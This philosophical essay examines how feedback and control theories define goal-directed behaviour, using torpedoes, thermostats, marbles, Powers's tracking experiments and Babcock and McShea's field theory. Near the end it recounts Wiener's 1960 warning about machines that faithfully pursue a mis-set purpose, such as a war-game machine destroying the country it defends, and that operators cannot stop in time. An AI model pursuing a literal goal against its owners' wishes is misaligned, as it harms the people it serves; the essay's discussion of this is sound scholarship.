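In the chase worked out earlier, the homing torpedo hit the ship in all four cases, so all four belong to *V*. The torpedo on a preset course hit only when the ship moved steadily east, so for that torpedo *V* contains one of the four. Counting the cases in *V* gives a clear measure of the difference between the torpedoes. The definition also covers a missing target, because it concerns what would happen in various circumstances, and an empty sea is a circumstance outside *V*.

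Unfortunately, a marble in a deep enough bowl is even more reliable than a T5 torpedo, which a fast ship can outrun. From a single starting point, the marble nearly always reaches the bottom, whether someone leaves it alone, blows on it, flicks it or briefly tilts the bowl.

Braithwaite thought explanations by goals were most useful when people had learned the variancy from experience and could not work it out from physical laws. A cat's owner knows that it will get to its food by one route or another without knowing anything about its nerves. Anyone with some physics can calculate what the marble will do, so talk of its goal adds nothing. This is good advice about when to mention goals, but it gives a strange result as a test of whether something has one. The Mark 24 torpedo would have had a goal for German submarine crews, who could not calculate how it would steer, but not for the engineers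 at Bell Laboratories, who could.

### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

The central idea of Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) is *directive correlation*, a match between a response and the circumstances it has to suit. Let *R* be the response, *E* the circumstances and *G* a later result. *R* and *E* are directively correlated with respect to *G* if an earlier event, *C*, influences both of them and the two stay matched as *C* varies. Had *C* been different, within some range, both *R* and *E* would have been different, and the new pair would still have produced *G*, while mismatched pairs would not. Sommerhoff called *C* the coenetic variable, from a Greek word for "common".

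With an anti-aircraft gun and predictor, for example, *C* is the aircraft's track while the crew follows it, *E* is the direction in which the aircraft continues, *R* is where the gun points, and *G* is a hit.

| | Gun aims ahead to the north | Gun aims ahead to the east |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flies on north | hit | miss |
| Aircraft flies on east | miss | hit |

If the track runs north, the aircraft will probably continue north, and the predictor points the gun that way. If the track had run east, the aircraft's later path and the gun's aim would both have changed, and the gun would still have hit it. A gun bolted in place pointing north may hit a northbound aircraft, but it is not directively correlated with the aircraft, because it would not have pointed east for an eastbound one.

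This definition requires no feedback during the act, so it includes the frog's strike at a fly, which fitted awkwardly into the 1943 account. The fly's position before the strike determines both where the fly is during the strike and where the tongue goes.

The marble seems to qualify too. Let *C* be a push, *E* the marble's distance from the bottom, and *R* its acceleration back. In a bowl that curves with a radius of 10 centimetres, a small rolling marble accelerates back at about 0.7 metres per second squared when it is 1 centimetre from the bottom, and at about 1.4 when it is 2 centimetres away. A harder push changes both the distance and the acceleration, and the two always match.

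But the laws of motion guarantee that the marble's acceleration matches its position. A marble 2 centimetres off centre cannot have the acceleration that belongs to 1 centimetre unless someone changes the bowl or the strength of gravity. A gun can point east while the aircraft flies north, and guns were often misaimed, so the predictor and its crew have to produce the match. To exclude the marble, Sommerhoff required that *R* and *E* be able to vary independently. Okasha calls this requirement "somewhat obscure", but Nagel adopted it.

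### Nagel's independent variables

In *The Structure of Science* (1961) and later articles, Nagel used two marks of a goal-directed system that resemble the ideas above. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts its behaviour to compensate for disturbances. The marble has both properties, so Nagel added the condition that the quantities governing the system must be independent. Bedau explains this to mean that, within certain limits, any value of one quantity is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

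Nagel's standard example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 percent. If the animal drinks, the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less into the blood. If it sweats, the opposite happens. The general laws of physics and chemistry allow a kidney to work slowly when there is too much water, and a diseased kidney may do so. The kidney's rate and the water level are therefore independent in Nagel's sense, although they vary together in a healthy animal. The marble's position, by contrast, determines the force that pushes it back.

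Bedau objects that it is unclear which quantities have to be independent, and he tests several interpretations on pendulums, which return to the bottom as the marble does. If the condition requires only that two independent quantities govern the system, a pendulum meets it when the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature, because temperature and gravity are independent. If it requires two independent forces that restore the system, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets it. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds to the water in the blood and not to the other.

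If the disturbance must instead be independent of the response, this rules out the pendulums but also most things that do have goals, since a healthy animal's response depends on the disturbance. Nagel answered by disregarding any dependence that the system itself creates. His example was the governor of a steam engine, which has two weighted arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. He said that if the governor is disconnected, any spread of the arms is compatible with any speed of the engine, so the link between them exists only because somebody connected them.

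Bedau replies that the marble passes this test too, because if someone shatters the bowl, the force that restores the marble no longer matches the force that disturbs it. But the two cases seem to differ. When an engineer unhitches the governor, the arms still have some spread and the engine still has some speed, so the two can be called independent. Shattering the bowl removes the restoring force, so nothing is left to be independent of the disturbing force. Nagel's last version is therefore stronger than Bedau allows. However, applying it requires taking the machine apart or knowing what would happen if one did, because an observer who watches an intact engine sees speed and spread change together, just as the marble's position and acceleration do.

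Bedau concludes that no added complexity will turn a pendulum into something with a goal, and that the missing element is value. A marble in a bowl has no goal of its own, but if it formed part of an animal's organ of balance, or if people used it to check whether a table was steady, its behaviour would be good for someone and serve a goal. By this standard the homing torpedo's behaviour is goal-directed because of what it does for its users, which is hard to reconcile with the 1943 claim that its purpose is intrinsic. It is also not obvious that every goal must benefit someone, since a person can pursue something that harms everyone concerned.

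All these attempts start from the assumption that the marble has no goal. Nagel thought that if we accepted that it had one, nearly every process would count as goal-directed and the term would no longer distinguish anything. This is a strong practical reason to deny that the marble has a goal, but it isn't a proof. Okasha points out that Nagel and others assumed both that they knew which processes were goal-directed and that goal-directedness was an objective matter rather than something people project onto nature.

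### Can an observer see feedback?

Taylor, Scheffler and other critics had attacked the treatment of objects as black boxes and the use of the word "teleological", but both sides had accepted "feedback" on more or less intuitive grounds. Wimsatt (1970) noticed this in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, a conference paper published in 1971, and argued that feedback is hard to define from outward behaviour alone.

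The ship in the earlier example, which steers for 90 degrees by correcting half the compass error at each step, can show why if we compare it with a second ship that has no compass. The second ship follows a preset list of turns, 8, 4, 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and has a gauge that measures how far each squall turns it. For every squall, it adds a half, then a quarter, then an eighth of the push, and so on, to its next turns. The table begins after three turns, when a squall has just knocked both ships back from 88 degrees to 78.

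| Step | First ship: error on the compass | First ship: turn | Second ship: turn from the two lists | Heading of both ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 84 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | ½ + 2½ = 3 | 87 |
| 3 | 3 | 1½ | ¼ + 1¼ = 1½ | 88½ |

The first ship uses negative feedback and the second never measures its error, but someone on shore could watch both through any number of squalls and see no difference.

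The observer can instead have a tug push against the bow. The first ship corrects its heading, while the second, whose gauge responds only to wind, stays off course. But a builder could add a gauge for pushes from tugs, and another for currents. For any finite list of disturbances, a builder could design a ship without feedback that passes every test on the list. So such tests cannot define feedback, but they can be good evidence of it, especially if the builder could not have expected them. Ashby's glass fibre was such a test, because he had not thought of it when he built the homeostat.

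Behaviour can also suggest feedback where most people would deny it. With a little friction, the marble obeys

acceleration = −*k* × distance from the bottom − *c* × speed

where *k* depends on the bowl and gravity and *c* on the friction. A motor that holds a shaft at a set angle can obey an equation of exactly the same form. It is even possible to draw the marble as a loop, in which its distance from the bottom determines the slope, the slope determines the force, and the force changes the distance. What separates the two is that an engineer can point to the part of the motor's circuit that measures the error, and can disconnect it and leave the motor and the shaft in working order. The bowl has no such part.

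This is a serious problem for the 1943 programme. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used feedback to define teleology but meant to judge objects only by their inputs and outputs. If those are not enough, they must either accept that whether the second ship counts as purposeful depends on how many disturbances the observer tries, or give up the restriction to outward behaviour and let the observer open the machine. It is then a fact that a Mark 24 works by negative feedback, because anyone can trace the signal from the hydrophones to the rudder motor and follow its effect back through the water.

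Looking inside the machine seems the better choice, although it contradicts the principle that Rosenblueth and Wiener defended against Taylor in 1950. They could still compare animals with machines, since a feedback loop can run through nerves as well as wires. Researchers who study cerebellar patients already look beyond outward behaviour when they compare models with and without a predictor.

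## The thermostat and the question of who sets the goal

An old mechanical thermostat contains a coil made of two metals that expand at different rates. As the air cools, the coil bends until it closes a switch and the boiler starts. As the air warms, the coil bends back and the boiler stops. A dial adjusts the temperature at which this happens. With the dial at 20 °C, the device keeps the air close to 20 through frosts, sunny afternoons and open doors. Anyone can trace the loop from coil to boiler to air and back to the coil, so this is clearly negative feedback, but it is less clear whose goal the 20 degrees is.

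### The dial, the user, the designer and the room

The dial arguably sets the thermostat's goal. If someone accidentally turns it to 24°C while dusting, the boiler heats the house to 24°C, although nobody wants that. If the owner goes away for a month and forgets to turn it down from 20°C, the boiler keeps the empty house at 20°C.

A thermostat's dial points to 20 degrees because a user turned it there. She may have wanted to be warm, to dry the washing, or to save money by not choosing 22. Her reasons explain the setting, but the thermostat works the same way whatever they were.

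The designer decided that the switch should close when the air is too cold. Suppose an electrician connects the same thermostat to an air conditioner without reversing the switch. If the air drops to 19, the cooling comes on and the room gets colder. The dial is still set to 20, the temperature the user wants, but the device now drives the room away from it. The number on the dial is a goal only because of a connection that the designer chose, although the designer set only the dial's range and left the user to choose 20 within it.

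The room is the least plausible source of the thermostat's goal. An unheated room has no tendency towards 20 degrees, and the thermostat regulates the temperature of its own coil, which can differ from the room's. If a lamp under the thermostat warms the coil by four degrees, the boiler keeps the coil at 20 and the rest of the room at 16. Similarly, T5 torpedoes homed in on sound, so some chased noisemakers instead of ships.

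Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as purposeful if an error measured against a goal controlled it, and a thermostat meets that condition wherever its goal came from. A critic could accept this and still deny that the goal is the thermostat's own. Hans Jonas made that objection to cybernetics in 1953.

### Jonas on serving a purpose and having one

Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied with Martin Heidegger, begins his article *A Critique of Cybernetics* with a habit of language. People describe a machine in terms of the human work it takes over, and then describe people in terms of the machine. Once a torpedo steers itself, people naturally say that it perceives its target, and soon afterwards that a helmsman is a kind of servomechanism. Jonas thought the cyberneticians had mistaken this exchange of words for a discovery.

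Jonas's main distinction is between serving a purpose and having one. A hammer serves a purpose that the carpenter has. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had put the target-seeking torpedo in a different class from the gun because the torpedo corrects its own course. Jonas thought this made the torpedo better at serving a purpose, but that the purpose still belonged to the people who fired it.

He then asked what the torpedo lacks that an animal has. The torpedo has something like senses and limbs, and a connection between them, but no wants. A fox's nose and legs explain how it finds a rabbit, but it runs after the rabbit because it is hungry. Jonas argued that cybernetics had tried to build purposive action out of perception and movement alone, leaving out the appetite or fear that gives an animal a reason to use either.

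Taylor had also said that a guided car lacks desires, but he did not explain why living things have them. Jonas traced them to metabolism. A living body constantly breaks down and replaces its own material, and it has to get new material from its surroundings. A machine such as a thermostat still exists when it is switched off, but an organism exists only as long as it keeps this process going, and it can fail. What happens therefore matters to the organism, and its ends come from this need to stay alive.

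Jonas also thought that cyberneticians made an exception of themselves. They explained other people's purposes as feedback, but put forward their own theory because they had reasons to think it true, and expected readers to weigh those reasons. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says purpose is nothing but feedback, but it has less force against the 1943 paper, which contains no claim that feedback accounts for reasoning.

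### A cybernetic reply

A cybernetician can accept the difference between serving a purpose and having one, and then ask how an organism stays alive. A large part of the answer is negative feedback, which keeps temperature, blood sugar and water within limits, as Cannon had described. An animal whose regulation fails soon dies. If an organism's purposes come from maintaining itself, then feedback is part of what gives the mouse its purposes.

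An engineer can also build a machine that depends on its own regulation. Suppose the thermostat runs on a battery that freezing would destroy. By keeping the house warm, the thermostat keeps itself working. Jonas could answer that this is an accident of the installation, and that the thermostat's need for warmth plays no part in what it does, since it would hold the house at 20 in the same way with a battery that could survive any frost. The engineer then has to make that need affect what the thermostat does. She adds a sensor that measures the battery's condition and raises the setting when cold begins to weaken it, whatever the user chose. Ashby's limits were meant to give a machine needs of roughly this kind.

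Jonas could answer that the mouse makes and renews its own parts, while the thermostat only protects parts made in a factory. A better battery sensor would not remove this difference. A weaker answer is that the engineer put the arrangement there. The mouse did not choose its metabolism, so if an end must come from the thing that has it, the mouse has none either.

Having a purpose may not depend on this difference. Some tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long, can dry out until their metabolism nearly stops, and then revive in water. While dry, they are almost as idle as a machine that isn't running. People also have purposes that work against their survival, such as rescuing a stranger from a burning house. Jonas could reply that only a creature that already cares about its own existence can come to care about a stranger's. That may be true of every creature so far, but it is a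 claim about how purposes first arose, and it does not rule out that they could arise differently in something else.

### What a control system controls

William Powers, an American who applied control engineering to psychology, asked where the set value comes from in the mouse and the thermostat. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, called this value the reference signal. A control system compares what it senses with this signal and acts to make the two match. The thermostat's reference signal is the position of its dial, which engineers put within reach because they build such devices for people to operate. Processes inside an organism, rather than a dial, set its reference signals, and for Powers "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose".

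On this account, a system controls what it senses, not what it does. When a lamp under the thermostat warms the coil, the boiler's output falls and the room gets cold, while the coil stays at 20 degrees. A designer who wants a warm room must therefore make sure that only the room's air warms the coil.

Powers demonstrated the principle with people at a computer screen. A practised subject held a stick, pivoted near the elbow, that moved a short bar of light up and down. The computer added a slowly changing random disturbance that the subject could not see. The bar's position was always

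bar = handle + disturbance

with all three in the same units. The subject had to keep the bar level with the middle row of a grid of dots for about a minute. The bar typically strayed from that row by only about 2 percent of the full scale, and the handle's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance.

A short calculation shows why. Measure everything from the middle row, and suppose that the subject moves the handle 30 units against every unit by which the bar is off. Once the movement has settled,

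bar = disturbance − 30 × bar, and therefore bar = disturbance ÷ 31

A disturbance that would have pushed the bar 31 millimetres off the row leaves it only 1 millimetre off, because moving the handle cancels the other 30. Powers estimated from a simulation that most practised subjects corrected at least this strongly. A heater that corrected equally strongly, with its dial set to 20 °C, would keep a house at about 19.5 °C when it would otherwise be at 5 °C.

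The correlation between the disturbance and the handle was normally above 0.99 in magnitude, while the correlation between the bar and either of them was normally below 0.1. Yet the subject could detect the disturbance only by watching the bar. A psychologist looking for the stimulus behind the hand movements would have found almost no connection between them and the bar, and might have ruled the bar out.

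In another run, Powers asked the subject to hold the bar in "some other position". The subject picked a position and held the bar there just as accurately. Powers then put four bars on the screen, each with its own disturbance, and one handle that moved two of them one way and two the other. Subjects picked a bar and held it steady while the other three wandered. If Powers covered the chosen bar with cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference. Some subjects learned less obvious kinds of control, such as keeping two bars level with each other as both drifted, or keeping three bars in a straight line. Powers counted at least 16 possibilities.

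The screen and the handle were the same in every case, so the difference came from the person. An observer can tell which feature someone is controlling by disturbing each in turn and seeing which one barely moves. This improves on the 1943 method, although Powers described the experiments only in general terms and did not say how many people took part.

Powers argued that an experimenter cannot set a subject's goal the way a householder sets a thermostat, because the experimenter cannot reach the subject's reference signal. If the subject holds the bar in the wrong place, the experimenter has to stop the run and persuade her to hold it somewhere else. This was his answer to the objection that he had set his subjects' goals himself, since they did what he asked.

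### The misplaced reference value

Powers blamed a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) for hiding all this, and said it had "misled a generation of life scientists". The diagram shows a control system with an arrow marked "input" coming in from the left. The system subtracts the feedback from this input, and the difference drives the output. Psychologists read "input" as a stimulus reaching the senses, like the reading on a thermostat's thermometer. According to Powers, it is the reference value, like the temperature set on the dial, and the senses belong at the other end of the diagram, where the feedback path leaves the output.

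The mistake matters because it makes purposes seem to come from outside. Engineers who studied people operating controls made a related mistake. They called the gap between a pointer and its mark the "error", but it is an error only for someone who wants the pointer on the mark. A pilot who wants to descend may deliberately keep the artificial horizon off centre.

Powers was right about the label, though he granted that Wiener took the diagram from engineering, where it makes sense. Hazen's 1934 definition of a servomechanism also used "input" for the value that the output should match. Powers's further claim that writers in half a dozen fields nearly always misread the diagram needs more evidence than the one later example he reproduced. Some early cyberneticians knew that an organism can change its own settings. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* credits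 Cannon with pointing out that demands on the body might alter the value it seeks. In a fever, for example, the body raises its own target temperature, so a patient whose target is 39 °C shivers at 38 °C.

His account also removes some difficulties in the 1943 definition, which placed the goal in an object outside the machine. The electric dog ran between two lamps, and homing torpedoes steered for an empty point between two noisemakers. These paths make sense if the dog acts to keep both cells lit and the torpedo acts to keep its left and right signals equal. The account also explains the cat at the empty mouse-hole, because the cat's reference can exist when the mouse does not.

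A drawback of this account is that a deceived system counts as successful. The thermostat with a lamp under it has reached its goal once its coil is at 20, however cold the room is. That is acceptable for a thermostat, but a mother who wants her son to come home safely wants him to be safe, not only to believe that he is. If a forged letter convinces her, she will stop worrying without having got what she wanted.

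### Who sets the highest value

In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), Powers proposed that a person's control systems form levels, with the higher ones setting reference signals for the lower ones. When someone drinks, one system keeps the hand moving toward the mouth by setting the reference signals that lower systems use to control how hard each muscle pulls. That system's own reference signal comes from a higher system. This would explain how a person can select "a specific purpose, not a specific movement", as Rosenblueth and colleagues had put it.

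A thermostat can have levels too. Suppose an outer controller keeps the heating bill at £100 a month by adjusting the temperature setting. At 20 °C the bill would be £124, and each degree costs £8, so the controller turns the setting down to 17 °C. Nobody chose that setting, and by Powers's standard it comes from inside the machine, but the owner chose the £100 budget. An engineer could add a third controller to set the budget, but someone would then have to set that controller's goal.

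The chain also ends in people. Powers thought that it rests on inherited reference values for conditions such as body temperature, and that a person's control systems reorganise themselves when these conditions go wrong. No one set these values. They come from evolution, as a thermostat's range comes from the factory. A person differs from the budget thermostat because she has many more levels inside her and nobody else can easily change the top one. Both are differences of degree, and putting the thermostat in a locked box would also make its top level harder for others to change.

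### Guidance from outside

Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea of Duke University reject the idea that goals come from within, for organisms as well as machines. They wrote in *An externalist teleology* (2021) that "guidance always comes from the outside". One of their examples is a homing torpedo. The noise of the target ship fills the water around the torpedo, so it still directs the torpedo back wherever a current carries it. The torpedo's electronics are necessary, but they contain no information about where the ship is.

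In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) use *field* to mean any larger physical structure that encloses a smaller thing and directs it. The earth's magnetic field guides a sea turtle to the beach where it hatched. Dung beetles use light from the sky to roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line, and they lose their way if an experimenter fits them with a cap that blocks that light. Babcock and McShea concluded that goal-directedness "always has an external origin".

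The theory deliberately counts a wide range of things as goal-directed. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl has a goal, though only minimally, so the marble that troubled Braithwaite and Nagel is no longer a counterexample. Fields can be made of almost anything. Mosquitoes in the Alaskan Arctic, for example, form one that drives caribou towards places with fewer mosquitoes. Nagel had feared that if marbles had goals, the word "goal" would no longer distinguish anything. Babcock and McShea reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that the concept of a mechanism is just as broad.

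A thermostat's response to the surrounding air, which the theory would treat as the field, depends on where the dial is set. Air at 18 °C starts the boiler if the dial is at 20 but not if it is at 16. Singleton's cart likewise moved toward a lamp as the Moth and away from the same lamp as the Bedbug.

Babcock and McShea considered a similar case, an organism that moves towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another because a gene switches. They saw two goal-directed systems here, with light directing the movement and some larger field in the body directing the gene. The thermostat's dial would likewise belong to a second system, the user, whose intentions they also count as a field. This is hard to take literally, because they insist that fields are physical and surround what they direct, and an intention in someone's head does not surround a thermostat. In *Recent Research*,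 a summary of his work, McShea calls the application to human wants "speculative".

If Babcock and McShea are right, neither the torpedo nor a turtle is *intrinsically* purposeful, so "intrinsically" no longer distinguishes machines from animals. Much of the 1943 account would still hold. Its torpedo follows "signals from the goal", which is close to what they mean by guidance from a field. A gun still differs from a torpedo because no field corrects the gun's aim.

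Something like "intrinsic" returns in Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* (2024). A field has to be outside the thing it guides, but both can lie inside a larger individual, as when chemical gradients in an embryo direct its cells. Babcock and McShea describe two swimmers moving away from a beach, one carried by a rip current and the other wanting to get away from some noisy children. The brain states behind the second swimmer's want are part of her, and she is an agent to the extent that the fields directing her are her own. A hurricane also has a little agency, because its rotating winds direct the eye that forms within it.

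By this measure, a Mark 24 has some agency, since one of its loops runs entirely inside the hull, and the budget thermostat has more than the plain one. But Babcock and McShea also hold that an outside field reduces agency. A bacterium wandering in plain water has more agency than one climbing towards food, and a beetle has more when it cannot see the sky. A Mark 24 circling in an empty sea would then have more than one closing on a submarine. They count this in their theory's favour, because organisms do well by giving up some control to their surroundings. But it also separates purpose from self-direction, which "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had joined in 1943, because the torpedo is most purposeful in that paper's sense when its direction comes least from itself.

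### The purpose put into the machine

By the end of the 1950s, Wiener was writing less about whether a machine's purpose was its own and more about whether it was the right one. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) discussed a draughts-playing program at IBM that used the record of earlier games to adjust the weight it gave to factors such as mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener used this example to reject the popular view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

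Wiener worried that machines might work faster than people could follow. Someone who wants to stop a machine in time needs to know what it is doing, and he compared an operator without this information to a patient with tabes dorsalis, whose muscles are sound but who cannot feel where his limbs are. In his examples, instructions have consequences that the people giving them did not intend. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine trained on war games might win on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend. Wiener warned that if we cannot interfere once such a machine has started, "the purpose put into the machine" must be the one we really want.

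A thermostat can go wrong in the same way. An owner who wants to protect her water pipes sets the thermostat in the hall to 10 °C and leaves a fire burning there. The fire keeps the hall above 10 °C, so the boiler never starts, and the pipes in the back wall freeze even though the thermostat works as set.

Wiener's 1960 warning about the purpose "put into" a machine is consistent with the 1943 account of intrinsic purpose if "intrinsic" means that the goal guides behaviour from inside the machine. The warning is not consistent with the stronger idea that the goal originates there, but "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not need that idea and never says that the torpedo gave itself a goal. The paper contrasts the torpedo with a gun, which pursues no purpose and so cannot pursue the wrong one. The 1960 warning depends on that contrast, because it concerns machines like the factory, which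 once running follows the goal in its program even where the owner's wishes differ.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) required an observer only to recognise a purpose in a machine's behaviour. Wiener's 1960 paper, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", also required someone to judge whether that purpose was a good one, and measuring error does not help with that judgement. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener connected the evaluation of human purposes with ethics and religion.

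### Did the 1943 authors imagine machines with new ends?

*Neurons Spike Back* (2018), a sociological history of artificial intelligence by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, credits the 1943 paper with the bolder idea of a self-correcting machine that used "probabilistic operators" and was capable of "modifying or adopting end goals". On their reading, these goals arose as the machine adapted to its own mistakes and were not internal to it.

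In the paper's account of feedback, by contrast, the error changes the behaviour but not the goal. The torpedo's target may move, but it remains the target, and the cat does not adopt a new goal when the mouse gets away. The paper contains no probabilistic operators, and it calls the torpedo's purpose intrinsic, which is hard to reconcile with ends that are "not internal". A mistake also cannot create a goal from nothing, because something counts as a mistake only relative to an existing goal. A room at 17 °C is three degrees too cold if the thermostat is set to 20 °C, and two degrees too warm if it is set to 15 °C.

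Cardon and colleagues may have attributed features of later machines to those of 1943. They describe Wiener's anti-aircraft device as continually comparing its earlier estimates with the target's real path, although the method he tested in December 1942 used preset weights. Their description fits the homeostat somewhat better, since that machine changed its own connections after a failure, but it still kept the limits Ashby had given it. Similarly, the draughts program changed its strategy but kept the goal of winning.

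The Mark 24 torpedo had no means of replacing its goal of steering towards the noise. If each rudder angle that its inner loop had to reach counts as a goal, the torpedo did change goals many times in a single run, but the outer loop set each angle in order to steer towards the noise.
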